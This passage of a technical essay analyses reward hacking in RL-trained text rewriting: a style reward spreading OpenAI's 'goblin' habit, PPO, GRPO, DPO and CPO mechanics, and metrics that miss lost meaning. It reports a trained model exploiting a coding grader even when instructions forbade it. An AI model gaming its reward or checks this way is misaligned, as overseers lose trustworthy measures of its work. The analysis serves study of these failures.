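The habit also spread beyond the personality. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without them. The absolute rise was probably smaller in those samples, because they probably had fewer mentions to begin with. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which some outputs with the habit went into the data for later supervised training, which made the habit more common still. It found many examples with goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's training data, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never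 had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without one.

OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5's training had already started by then, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of goblins.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of spread under controlled conditions in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, though with supervised examples instead of a style reward. They trained small open models on answers that always mentioned a goblin. When the examples appeared only with certain persona instructions, the trained model mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers under those instructions and 0.4% under others. When the model had first learned the habit with no special instructions, the same persona training brought the rates to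 72.8% under the persona instructions and 68.0% under others. Much of that spread came from the initial training, which alone produced a rate of 46.4% under other instructions.

These results suggest that a habit can stay with the persona in which a model learned it, so something else probably helped OpenAI's goblin habit spread beyond its original persona. The reuse of outputs as training data may have contributed, as may reinforcement learning itself. When Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding problems with an exploitable grader, the model exploited the grader in 49.8% of answers under the training instructions and in 53.6% under instructions that forbade doing so.

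The goblin case shows a style reward spreading a verbal habit. OpenAI published no figures on whether the answers with goblins were less accurate or less complete, so the case does not establish that meaning was lost. An answer can use a goblin as a metaphor and still be accurate and complete. The standard is stricter in style transfer, where a rewrite must keep the content of its source, and adding a goblin changes that content, even if only slightly.

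### Telling better style from a better exploit

The reward went up in every case of gaming where the reports give a reward curve or a final score, so anyone who watched only the reward would have seen a success. People found the faults through a Sudoku checker, a comparison with human translations, a count of repeated phrases, or user complaints, all of which were outside the reward. For a style classifier, the most important outside check is to compare the rewrite with its source.

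Researchers now consider some of these risks when they build style rewards. In *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write stories in the style of Mark Twain, Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Thomas Hardy. Their main reward came from a judge that scores how similar two texts are in style. They chose it from four candidates partly by how rarely each gave high scores to pairs of texts by different authors, because such errors "can otherwise enable reward hacking".

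They also paired texts in the judge's training data only within the same fiction category, to limit the influence of subject matter. For many of the pairs, they had a language model rewrite some of the sentences, so that the judge's training included machine-written prose before it scored any. Training increased the average gap between same-author and different-author scores from 0.057 to 0.406.

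That gap describes the judge's performance on texts its designers collected, and it doesn't rule out errors on stories the policy later learns to write. After reward training, the stories had an average style score of 0.893, higher than those of the open models in the comparison. But the score came from the same reward pipeline that had trained the policy, so it would rise whether the model imitated Austen better or found a pattern that the judge overrates.

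## How PPO, DPO and CPO push the model toward the reward

The three algorithms tried in ASTRAPOP use the style reward differently. PPO scores the policy's new rewrites throughout training. Liu and colleagues used DPO and CPO offline, so both learn from a fixed set of ranked pairs and never score the policy's later rewrites.

### PPO: a penalised score and a clipped step

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. To apply it to rewriting, the policy first writes a rewrite y of the source x, and the reward model gives it a score r(x, y). The training program then subtracts the KL penalty:

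R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · ln [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, describes this as the standard approach. Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues (2024) use the same penalised objective in *TAROT*, a system that rewrites texts to hide who wrote them. For a single rewrite, the penalty is β times a log-ratio, which is negative if the policy is less likely than the reference model to produce that rewrite. The log-ratio's average over many of the policy's rewrites is the KL divergence.

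In the earlier example, the faithful rewrite of the lyric scores 0.6 on style, the opening of *Richard III* scores 1.0, and the policy has moved from probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 for each. With β at 0.2, the value in ASTRAPOP's PPO runs, the reward after the penalty is 0.6 − 0.2 × ln(0.5/0.9) ≈ 0.72 for the faithful rewrite and 1.0 − 0.2 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.68 for *Richard III*. The faithful rewrite now has the higher reward, so the next update moves the policy slightly back toward it. With β at 0.05, the rewards would be about 0.63 and 0.92, and the policy would keep moving toward *Richard III*. The formula doesn't compare either output with the lyric, so the penalty favours the faithful rewrite here only because the reference model gave it a higher probability.

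PPO also trains a second network, called the value function, to predict the penalised reward. The advantage A measures how far the actual reward exceeded this prediction. The update makes the tokens in the rewrite more probable if A is positive and less probable if A is negative.

The size of that change is where clipping comes in. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the rewrite. PPO maximises the average of

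min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where clip replaces any ρ outside the range with the nearest end of the range. Schulman and colleagues suggest 0.2 for ε. Suppose the policy gave "winter" a probability of 0.10 at some point in a rewrite with a positive advantage. Raising that to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further adds nothing. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as removing the incentive to leave the range. The limit is soft, because updates for other tokens can still carry "winter" past 0.12.

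The clipping limit also resets in each round. The updated policy writes the next batch of rewrites, and the probability of "winter" can rise by another fifth. After ten rounds, it could have gone from 0.10 to about 0.62 without exceeding the limit in any of them. Clipping therefore keeps one noisy batch of scores from ruining the policy, but it doesn't limit total drift. The KL penalty discourages that drift because the penalty is always measured from the same reference model.

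Clipping and the KL penalty are easy to confuse because Schulman and colleagues also tested a different KL penalty, which measured distance from the previous policy. They compared it with clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale on which a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. Clipping averaged 0.82 at its best setting and the penalty averaged 0.74, while training with neither averaged −0.39. Like clipping, this penalty limits the size of each update, so a rewriting model could still drift any distance from its supervised baseline over many rounds.

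### GRPO: comparing rewrites within a group

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, became a common online method in 2025 and 2026, although *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity* still used PPO. Like PPO, GRPO samples from the current policy, and it normally uses clipping and a KL penalty too. The main difference is that it has no value function. It samples a group of outputs for each input and uses their average score as the expected reward. In its usual form, the advantage of output i is

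A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Suppose the policy writes four versions of the lyric. Three are faithful and get style scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the fourth is the opening of *Richard III*, with a score of 1.0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. The update makes all three faithful versions less probable. Scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.54 would give the same advantages, so a small difference that may be noise in the classifier can move the policy as much as a large one.

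Liu, Bahja and colleagues trained their story-writing model with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that leaves out the division by the standard deviation and so avoids this amplification. They used 16 samples per prompt. With GRPO, they needed neither a value network nor the accepted and rejected examples that DPO requires.

PPO and GRPO both reinforce text that the policy already produces, and the effect can spread from one input to another. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) analyses how this happens. Before predicting a token, a language model turns the preceding text into a list of numbers. In two models of about 3 billion parameters, these lists were fairly similar even for unrelated samples, with average cosines of 0.61 and 0.66. Tomihari splits each update into two components and proves that, if no two lists point in opposing directions, one component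 raises the rewarded token more than any other, whatever the context. Rewarding "winter" in one rewrite would then also make "winter" more likely in rewrites of other texts. The second component can distinguish between contexts, so the spread isn't complete. The analysis may help explain how a rewarded word, such as "conduct" in Pang and colleagues' translation experiment, can turn up in sentences where it makes no sense.

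### From classifier scores to preference pairs

DPO and CPO learn from preference pairs instead of scores. In Rafailov and colleagues' original design for DPO, the reference model generates two outputs for each input and a person chooses the better one. For style transfer, a reward model can replace the person. Loiseau and colleagues sample rewrites and rank them with the same reward they use for PPO. Liu and May sample several rewrites of each text and use the one with the highest reward as the winner and the one with the lowest as the loser.

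Ranking discards the size of the difference between scores. An output that scores 0.01 higher than the alternative gets the same label as one that scores 0.5 higher, even if a difference of 0.01 is within the classifier's margin of error.

If the reward measures only style, sampling more rewrites can make the highest-scoring one less likely to be faithful. If one rewrite in ten is unfaithful and the classifier scores every unfaithful rewrite above every faithful one, the highest-scoring rewrite is unfaithful 19% of the time with two samples and 65% with ten. With ten samples, most preference pairs would therefore label an unfaithful rewrite as the better one, even though only a tenth of the reference model's rewrites are unfaithful.

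Liu and May found the opposite effect with a reward that combined style, meaning and fluency. When they cut the number of samples to two, the style score on their eleven-style dataset barely changed, from 0.746 to 0.745, but the meaning score fell from 0.801 to 0.688. This is probably because a larger sample more often contains a rewrite that is good in both style and meaning.

A wider reward gap between the winner and loser in each pair raised the style score but lowered the meaning score. When Liu and May used a random rewrite as the loser instead of the lowest-scoring one, the style score fell to 0.640 and the meaning score rose to 0.836. When they used the second-best rewrite, the style score fell further, to 0.592.

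Even with a combined reward, the winner of a pair can be worse than the loser on meaning if its style is good enough to compensate. Liu and May call this a reversed score. When a large share of the pairs had reversed scores for one quality, the trained model got worse at that quality. A reward that measures only style doesn't limit how many pairs are reversed on meaning.

### DPO: the reference model inside the loss

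DPO, short for direct preference optimization, starts from the same objective as PPO, which is average reward minus β times the KL divergence. The policy that maximises it has a known formula, which multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged that formula to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β ln [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β ln Z(x)

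Z(x) is the rescaling factor. Calculating it would take a great deal of computation, because it sums over every possible output. But it depends only on the source text, so it cancels in a comparison of two rewrites of the same source.

Rafailov and colleagues combined this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices between two options. It sets the probability that the winner y_w beats the loser y_l at σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into a probability. Substituting the expression for the reward gives the DPO loss:

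L_DPO = −ln σ( β ln [ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β ln [ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

Training lowers the loss by widening the gap between the two log-ratios, and the program never computes a KL divergence. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as entering implicitly through the reference model. In the derivation, β converts log-ratios into rewards, so the larger β is, the less the policy has to change to account for a given preference.

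DPO matches PPO's objective only if the labels behave as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Under that model, with style scores of 1.0 and 0.6, the opening of *Richard III* should beat the faithful rewrite in only about 60% of comparisons, since σ(0.4) ≈ 0.60. With β at 0.2, the loss would then be lowest at a gap of 0.4/0.2 = 2 nats. But a classifier puts the same text first every time it compares the two, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, whatever the value of β.

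The pressure weakens as the gap grows, because the loss gradient contains a factor that shrinks once the policy ranks the pair correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this factor could cause the model to degenerate. The learning rate and the number of passes through the data also limit how far the policy moves. So for pairs ranked by a classifier, β influences the drift in DPO but doesn't alone determine how far the policy finally drifts.

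### CPO: dropping the reference model

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) developed CPO for machine translation in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They wanted to avoid a practical cost of DPO, which has to store two models and run every pair through both. CPO replaces the reference model with a uniform distribution, which gives every output the same probability. The reference terms then cancel, and Xu and colleagues add a likelihood term for the winner:

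L_CPO = −ln σ( β ln π(y_w | x) − β ln π(y_l | x) ) − ln π(y_w | x)

The justification for the first term of the CPO loss is a proof that this term is an upper bound on the DPO loss, up to a constant. The proof assumes that the reference model is an ideal policy that already matches the distribution of winners. The supervised baseline is a different model, so the proof doesn't show that CPO keeps the policy near that baseline.

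The second term is ordinary supervised training with the winner as the correct answer. Xu and colleagues derive it from a limit on the KL divergence between the distribution of winners and the policy. That divergence doesn't involve the reference model, so CPO has no KL penalty toward it, and CPO's β only scales the comparison between winner and loser. ASTRAPOP used a β of 0.1 for CPO and 0.5 for DPO, but these values don't show which method held the policy closer to the baseline. Liu and colleagues credit the KL penalty for the fairly good meaning scores of all three ASTRAPOP versions, but it cannot explain the CPO version's scores.

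The protection the likelihood term gives depends on how the winners were chosen. In Xu and colleagues' main data, each winner was the best of three translations: one by GPT-4, one by their own model and one by a person. Two large evaluation models scored each translation against the source, so imitating the winner teaches accuracy as well as fluency. Xu and colleagues found that removing either term of the loss made the translations worse.

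When winners are chosen for style alone, the likelihood term can still keep them from becoming less probable, and it can preserve fluency if they are fluent. If the winners were sampled from the reference model, the term also keeps the policy close to some of the text that model writes. But it protects meaning only to the extent that the winners are faithful. In the example with ten samples, the reference model was unfaithful 10% of the time, but 65% of the winners were unfaithful, and the likelihood term would train the policy to match the winners.

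### One pair under both losses

Suppose the winner is the opening of *Richard III*, with a log-probability of −12 under the reference model, and the loser is a faithful rewrite with a log-probability of −8. The faithful rewrite is about 55 times as likely under that model, since e⁴ ≈ 55. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, and β is 0.1 for both methods.

DPO and CPO both push the log-probability of the unfaithful winner up and that of the faithful loser down. The strength of each push is how fast the loss changes with that log-probability. For DPO, it starts at 0.05 in each direction. For CPO, it is 0.06 on the loser and 1.06 on the winner, of which 1 comes from the likelihood term. That term contributes less in software that averages it over the winner's tokens.

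DPO and CPO also treat the reference model's preference for the faithful rewrite differently. DPO's loss depends only on how the policy's probabilities have changed relative to the reference model's, so the loss can fall while the faithful rewrite remains the more likely of the two. CPO compares the policy's probabilities directly, so its preference term penalizes the policy for making the faithful rewrite more likely.

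The table shows the losses at the start of training and for two possible results, one where the winner gains probability and one where both rewrites lose it.

| | Start | Winner rises | Both fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the unfaithful winner | −12 | −10 | −14 |
| Log-probability of the faithful loser | −8 | −9 | −20 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.554 | 0.313 |
| CPO preference term | 0.913 | 0.744 | 0.437 |
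| CPO likelihood term | 12 | 10 | 14 |
| CPO loss | 12.913 | 10.744 | 14.437 |

The DPO loss is lowest when both rewrites become less probable, because the loser's probability falls further than the winner's. The CPO loss is lowest when the winner becomes more probable, because the likelihood term adds 1 to the loss for every nat that the winner's log-probability falls. In both cases the faithful rewrite, which is the loser, becomes less probable.

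### When both outputs lose probability

Researchers have often seen the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected outputs fall in real DPO runs. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement, and defines it as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred outputs while the loss is also falling. The probabilities of all possible texts sum to 1, so if both outputs become less likely, the total probability of other texts must rise, and offline training never scores those texts.

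Razin and colleagues showed the effect with a single prompt and one-word answers. They trained OLMo-1B, a small language model, to prefer "No" to "Never". At its lowest point in training, the probability of "No" had fallen from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained most. In other cases the displacement was harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

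Training a chat version of Llama-3-8B solely to refuse unsafe requests had more serious consequences. The model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In more than 70% of the preference pairs, both the preferred and the rejected responses were refusals.

In their explanation, DPO moves the model along the difference between the two outputs, so whatever the outputs have in common cancels. "No" and "Never" share a negative meaning, and once that cancels, the remaining direction can favour words unrelated or opposed to both. In tests on general preference data, pairs that the model represented as more similar caused larger falls in the preferred output's probability. Pairs with low similarity raised that probability, so displacement isn't inevitable. The number of edits needed to turn one output into the other didn't predict the effect.

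The explanation by Razin and colleagues suggests a risk for style transfer, although they didn't study it. Two faithful rewrites of the same sentence share their meaning and differ mainly in style. If the shared part cancels, the update follows the difference in style, and the loss doesn't keep probability on texts with the source's meaning. A policy could then drift toward stylish, unfaithful text even if every preferred text in its training data was faithful. The pair with *Richard III* carries less risk of displacement because its two texts have little in common, but it directly rewards dropping the source's meaning.

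A likelihood term on the winner, like the one in CPO, reduces displacement. In the refusal experiment, adding one to DPO prevented the drop in refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar outputs worked better, raising the refusal rate above its starting level. Xu and colleagues found that adding the term to DPO also improved their translations considerably. Liu and May chose CPO partly because earlier work had found the term important when training runs for several rounds.

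A meaning term in the reward doesn't control everything else that changes. Liu and May saw repetition and invented content in some of their CPO model's rewrites, even though their reward included this term. They suspect that training disproportionately raised the probability of tokens that are common in the target style.

Fresh samples may also help. Tomihari, Ren and Sutherland found in 2025 that DPO on pairs from outside the current policy can produce a "squeezing effect", in which pushing down an already unlikely output concentrates probability on the output that was already most likely. They also found advantages in using pairs generated by the current policy. Fresh pairs let the reward model score the texts that have gained probability, which offline training never does. But if the reward measures only style, a stylish text that has lost the source's meaning will become the preferred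 text in the next pair.

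## How much meaning was lost in the experiments

ASTRAPOP's reward had no term for meaning. Liu and colleagues measured how much meaning its rewrites lost on two tasks. The loss was small on both by their automatic score, but people who rated a sample of the rewrites found a larger loss.

### ASTRAPOP's two tasks

In the first task, the system rewrote Reddit posts by 100 source authors in the styles of 100 target authors. A single model handled every author. It was trained on two posts by each of 10,000 other users, and for each rewrite it received five posts by the target author as examples.

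The second task used the student essays. Liu and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the eleven native languages. They worked with segments of up to 128 tokens, because language models such as GPT-3.5-turbo tended to drop information when they paraphrased longer documents. Each system rewrote each of 1,100 test essays in the styles of the ten other language groups, producing 11,000 rewrites.

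The two style scores for Reddit come from Patel, Andrews and Callison-Burch (2022), in *Low-Resource Authorship Style Transfer*. Let s, t and o be the LUAR embeddings of the source author's posts, the target author's posts and the rewrites, and let sim be a similarity that equals 1 when two embeddings point the same way. Then

toward = max( sim(o, t) − sim(s, t), 0 ) / ( 1 − sim(s, t) )

away = ( 1 − max( sim(o, s), sim(t, s) ) ) / ( 1 − sim(t, s) )

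The toward score is how far the rewrites moved toward the target author, as a share of the distance they could have moved. The away score is their distance from the source author, as a share of the distance between the two authors, capped at 1.

The ASTRAPOP paper swaps the names of these two formulas. The mistake seems to affect only the formulas, because the paper's results fit the original definitions. For example, when STYLL ran on the language model BLOOM, Patel and colleagues reported scores of 0.11 for toward and 0.70 for away on randomly chosen authors, and the ASTRAPOP paper reports 0.117 and 0.796.

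For the essays, the toward score is the increase in the number of texts the classifier assigns to the target group, divided by the largest possible increase. Liu and colleagues measured how well meaning was preserved on both tasks with SBERT similarity, which compares embeddings of the source and the rewrite.

| Model | Reddit, toward | Reddit, SBERT | Essays, toward | Essays, SBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
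| Supervised | 0.137 | 0.754 | 0.286 | 0.917 |
| PPO | 0.147 | 0.729 | 0.299 | 0.905 |
| DPO | 0.164 | 0.733 | 0.490 | 0.915 |
| CPO | 0.165 | 0.726 | 0.655 | 0.897 |

SBERT similarity fell in all six comparisons with the supervised model, and every drop was statistically significant. But Liu and colleagues trained each model only once, so their tests don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

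On Reddit, the gain in style was small too. Even the CPO model covered only about a sixth of the possible distance to the target author. On the essays, CPO more than doubled the toward score, and the SBERT score fell by 0.020. DPO also made a substantial gain there, and the SBERT score fell by only 0.002.

Liu and colleagues also trained models with one style term at a time, and the results suggest that the Reddit loss came from the AWAY term. With only the TOWARD term and the length penalty, DPO raised the toward score from 0.137 to 0.148 and SBERT from 0.754 to 0.761. With only the AWAY term, SBERT fell to between 0.710 and 0.729, depending on the algorithm. One plausible reason is that changing the subject can raise AWAY. The essays did not show this pattern, as CPO's SBERT score was lower with TOWARD alone (0.897) than with AWAY alone (0.909).

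Two features of the evaluation make these results look better than they may be. As in the story-writing experiment, the style scores come from the same models that supplied the reward, so they can't separate better style from exploited errors. And Liu and colleagues judged overall performance by a joint score that tolerates a large loss of meaning:

joint = √( √(toward × away) × SBERT )

On the essays, the joint score rose from 0.659 for the supervised model to 0.827 for CPO. Given CPO's style scores, its SBERT score could have fallen to 0.57 before its joint score dropped below the supervised model's. The lowest SBERT score of any system on the essays was 0.738.

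### What human raters found

Liu and colleagues asked people to rate essays rewritten by the supervised model, CPO, and two earlier systems, STEER and STYLL. For content, a rating of 2 meant that at least 75% of the meaning matched the source, 1 meant 50% to 75%, and 0 meant less than half. For style, raters saw three examples from the source group and three from the target group, and chose which group the rewrite resembled.

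| System | SBERT | Content rating (0 to 2) | Raters chose target style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.917 | 1.267 | 51.6% |
| CPO | 0.897 | 1.018 | 53.7% |
| STEER | 0.879 | 1.279 | 69.0% |
| STYLL | 0.854 | 0.955 | 62.2% |

The gap in content between the supervised model and CPO was statistically significant. The human ratings and SBERT measure different things, so a fall of 0.249 on one can't be compared directly with a fall of 0.020 on the other. But STYLL did worst on both, so it can serve as a common reference point. CPO fell about a third of the way from the supervised model to STYLL by SBERT, and about four fifths of the way by the human ratings.

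CPO also scored higher than STEER on SBERT, but the raters scored STEER much higher. STEER's reward included a score for meaning, which may explain its higher rating, although the two systems differ in many other ways.

The raters did not notice CPO's gain in style. They chose the target group for 53.7% of its rewrites, where guessing would give 50%, and no difference in style between systems was statistically significant. The policy may have exploited the classifier, or the raters may have missed real differences, since few people can tell a Korean speaker's English from a Turkish speaker's. Patel and colleagues found that untrained people matched a Reddit post to the correct one of two authors 77.6% of the time, compared with 84% for the embedding model, so people miss some differences in style that a trained model detects.

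The sample was small, with ten rewrites per target language, or 110 per system, and up to three ratings for each. Ratings of the same rewrite are not independent, so if the significance test counted them separately, it overstated the certainty. The study also covered only the essays and only CPO, which had the largest drop in SBERT on the essays, so it doesn't show how much meaning people would find missing from the DPO rewrites or the Reddit posts.

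Some of the lower ratings may reflect spelling. The CPO model had learned to imitate learners' mistakes, and a text full of errors can seem to convey less than it does. But the model also left out content in the paper's own example. A student had written that the influence of advertisements is "worth commendable". The supervised model's version states that advertisements "should be praised". CPO's version omits the praise. It opens with the claim that advertisements have "alot effec on the custumers" and then describes how they make products look better. Liu and colleagues present the example as a success in style, and it does match the learners' style, including their typing errors.

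### Why SBERT similarity can miss lost meaning

Like the LUAR style score, SBERT similarity is the cosine between two embeddings, here those of the source and the rewrite. Liu and colleagues averaged it over the test texts. The calculation includes no check of individual claims, so a false statement affects the score only by changing the embedding of the whole text.

A simplified model shows how small that effect can be. Suppose the embedding of an essay is the average of the embeddings of its ten sentences, and any two different sentences on its topic have a cosine of 0.5. Replacing one sentence with another on the same topic lowers the essay's score from 1 to 0.99, and replacing two lowers it to 0.98. Real embedding models are more complicated, but a drop of 0.02 could still reflect a considerable change in content.

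Negation is a difficult case for the same reason. "I'm sorry that it's over" has the opposite meaning to the song lyric, but differs by one word and is about the same thing. An invented detail also lowers the score only a little if it fits the topic. Nor does a score of zero mark the point where the meaning is lost, since two students' answers to the same essay question will probably have a fairly high similarity even if they disagree.

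The score can also overstate how much meaning was lost, because a change of style moves the embedding too. Some of CPO's drop in SBERT may therefore come from the new style rather than lost content, and it's impossible to tell how much from the score alone.

Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, tested this weakness directly. They built a set of 500 rewrites, two for each source sentence. One kept the content but changed the style a lot, while the other changed the style less but contained a planted error (a swapped, missing or invented fact). In one example, the president of China is having lunch with the Brazilian president in the source, but with the first lady in the faulty rewrite.

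The cosine similarity of sentence embeddings had an average correlation of 0.62 with human ratings of content on the outputs of existing style transfer systems. The correlation was 0.01 on the new test set. It was −0.50 on the part that included the presidents, so rewrites with higher similarity tended to get lower content ratings there.

Pauli and colleagues' result means that a high similarity score is weak evidence that the facts are intact. It doesn't mean that SBERT was useless on ASTRAPOP's essays, where it ranked STYLL last, as the raters did. Pauli and colleagues used a different embedding model, LaBSE, and their test was deliberately hard, because the faulty rewrites were also the ones closest to the source in wording.

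### Language-model judges and entailment scores

The main alternative in recent work is to have a large language model compare the source with the rewrite and rate how well the content has survived. Pauli and colleagues told their judge, Llama 3 70B, which style the rewrite was meant to have, so that it could ignore changes the style required. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.64 on the existing system outputs, about the same as cosine similarity. On rewrites written by people, the correlation was 0.59 for the judge and 0.46 for cosine similarity. The judge's lead was by far the widest on the test with planted errors, where its correlation reached 0.82.

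LLM judges don't always match human ratings of content better than cosine similarity does. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compared content scores with human ratings for two tasks. On English texts with abuse removed, GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.46 with the human ratings, against 0.28 for cosine similarity. On English reviews changed from positive to negative or the reverse, cosine similarity did better, with 0.54 against GPT-4's 0.42. The second task is an unusual test of meaning because the rewrite is supposed to reverse the reviewer's opinion, so a judge has to decide what else counts as content. The smaller Llama-3.1 8B did worse than cosine similarity on both tasks.

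The most recent comparison, *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, covers ten languages and models from 2026. Jangra and de Wynter (2026) collected about 10,000 source texts, each with two rewrites in the style of a given example, and had three people rate the factual accuracy of every rewrite. They then tested whether automatic scores could pick the more accurate of two rewrites when people saw a clear difference. They measured agreement with the raters using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 and the open model Gemma4-12B scored 0.91. LaBSE similarity scored 0.76, and edit distance, which counts the character changes between two texts, scored 0.75.

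The judges' lead was much smaller when the task was to score one rewrite at a time. On this task, the rank correlations with human ratings were 0.45 for GPT-5.5, 0.50 for Gemma4-12B and 0.41 for both LaBSE and edit distance. One difficulty was that most rewrites had few factual errors, which left little variation to detect.

Jangra and de Wynter also found that simple scores could compete with the best judges on factual accuracy after being calibrated to human ratings for each language. That makes the scores more useful for evaluation, but it requires collecting those ratings, and the calibration may no longer hold once a policy is trained on the score.

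Entailment scores estimate whether one text entails another, meaning that the second must be true whenever the first is. A faithful rewrite and its source should entail each other, and different errors break entailment in different directions. If a rewrite of the lyric says only "It's over", the lyric entails the rewrite, but the rewrite doesn't entail the lyric. If the rewrite adds that the singer has moved to Paris, it still entails the lyric, but the lyric no longer entails it. If a rewrite says the singer is sorry, neither text entails the other.

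Patel and colleagues measured meaning with a score of this type, the Mutual Implication Score. They subtracted the average score between the source and target authors' own posts, so that copying a post by the target author scored 0. Liu and colleagues used SBERT instead, because the Mutual Implication Score had been trained on very short texts and their test texts were much longer.

The change of measure may have affected which systems seemed to keep the most meaning. On randomly chosen Reddit authors, STRAP scored at most 0.16 on Patel and colleagues' measure, while STYLL with BLOOM scored 0.54. In the ASTRAPOP paper, STRAP scored 0.650 on SBERT and STYLL scored 0.546. But STRAP used GPT-2 in the earlier test and the much larger LLaMA-2-7B in the later one, which alone could explain the reversal. The evaluations by Pauli, Mukherjee and Jangra and their colleagues don't include an entailment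 score, so they don't show whether such a score would have caught the losses that SBERT missed.

### TAROT: similarity in the reward

TAROT, the system that rewrites texts to hide who wrote them, shows that rewarding similarity in meaning doesn't guarantee accurate rewrites. Loiseau and colleagues rewarded it for low LUAR similarity to the source, which protects the author's privacy, and for high similarity to the source under a general-purpose embedding model, which was meant to preserve the content.

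In one example, a film reviewer loved the story "even though it was a tad corny at times" and praised the acting. The DPO version replaces the criticism and the praise for the acting with the claim that the story is "full of action, personality and humour", none of which the review mentions.

Some of the meaning was lost before reward training. The supervised model, which had learned to simplify news articles, had already removed the word "corny" and added that "the writing was excellent". The PPO version also left out the criticism and called the story "well-written". Only the DPO version dropped the praise for the acting.

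The averages on film reviews show the same trend. ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order, fell from 43.2 for the supervised model to 38.7 for PPO and 29.1 for DPO. BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual words, fell from 85.6 to 84.5 and 80.6. A score for grammatical acceptability rose from 66.7 to 74.5 and 81.1, so the rewrites became more grammatical as they moved further from the source. Shared wording is a poor measure of lost meaning for a system meant to change the wording, but the example suggests that some of the drop came from lost content.

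The way Loiseau and colleagues built the preference pairs probably made the DPO version worse. PPO trained on the sum of the similarity and privacy scores. For DPO, the published algorithm kept a pair only if the two rewrites differed by less than 0.05 in similarity and by more than 0.10 in privacy, and then labelled the more private one as the winner. Because similarity never decided which rewrite won, DPO didn't train the model to prefer the more faithful one.

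Loiseau and colleagues also trained versions without the similarity term. Removing it lowered the average similarity between source and rewrite from 0.825 to 0.421 with PPO, whose outputs shrank to a few words, and from 0.738 to 0.633 with DPO. The term therefore prevented the worst failures, although it did not prevent an invented compliment. Loiseau and colleagues accept some change in content because they want the rewrites to remain useful for tasks such as classifying sentiment. Someone who wanted to publish the review under a false name would need a stricter standard.

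### Style intensity in 2026

*Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity*, a more recent paper, compares the supervised stage with the reward stage. The model rewrote news summaries for four reading levels, from elementary school to college, and Yelp reviews for five levels of sentiment. The PPO reward combined a meaning term with a style score for the whole text, one for word choice, or both.

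The table shows the average distance from the requested style (lower is better) and the ROUGE-L between the source and the rewrite (higher means more shared wording).

| Training | Reading level, distance | Reading level, ROUGE-L | Sentiment, distance | Sentiment, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 8.81 | 60.54 | 0.223 | 45.18 |
| PPO, whole-text score | 6.39 | 59.02 | 0.219 | 48.15 |
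| PPO, both scores | 5.86 | 58.30 | 0.219 | 47.80 |
| PPO, word-choice score | 5.55 | 56.97 | 0.220 | 47.97 |

For reading level, every improvement in style came with a fall in the wording shared with the source, and the fall was largest for the reward that improved style most. For sentiment, the reward stage hardly changed the style score, and shared wording went up. In these experiments, then, shared wording fell where the reward changed the style substantially.

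The paper attributes the fall in ROUGE-L to the measure itself. In its example, the source sentence is "The scientist did careful tests to get correct results." One college-level version, in which the scientist "did careful experiments to obtain precise results", scores 66.67. Another, in which the scientist "carefully implemented the experiments to ensure precise results", scores only 52.63, although it keeps the meaning about equally well and is further from the original style. This is a fair objection to reading the fall as lost meaning, but it applies equally to the sentiment results, where the rise may mean only that the model copied more of the source.

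The meaning term may have helped, but the paper reports no run without it. The term works much like BERTScore, whose correlation with human ratings in Pauli and colleagues' tests was 0.69 on ordinary system outputs but 0.11 on the rewrites with planted errors. The analysis headed "factual consistency" checks whether a classifier recognises the requested sentiment, so it doesn't show whether the facts match.

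The paper's showcase example contains the kind of error these measures can miss. A restaurant review advises readers to order the pitcher of beer because it is a great deal. In the college-level version, it is "imperative to reserve a pitcher of lager".

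## How a KL penalty holds the model near its supervised baseline

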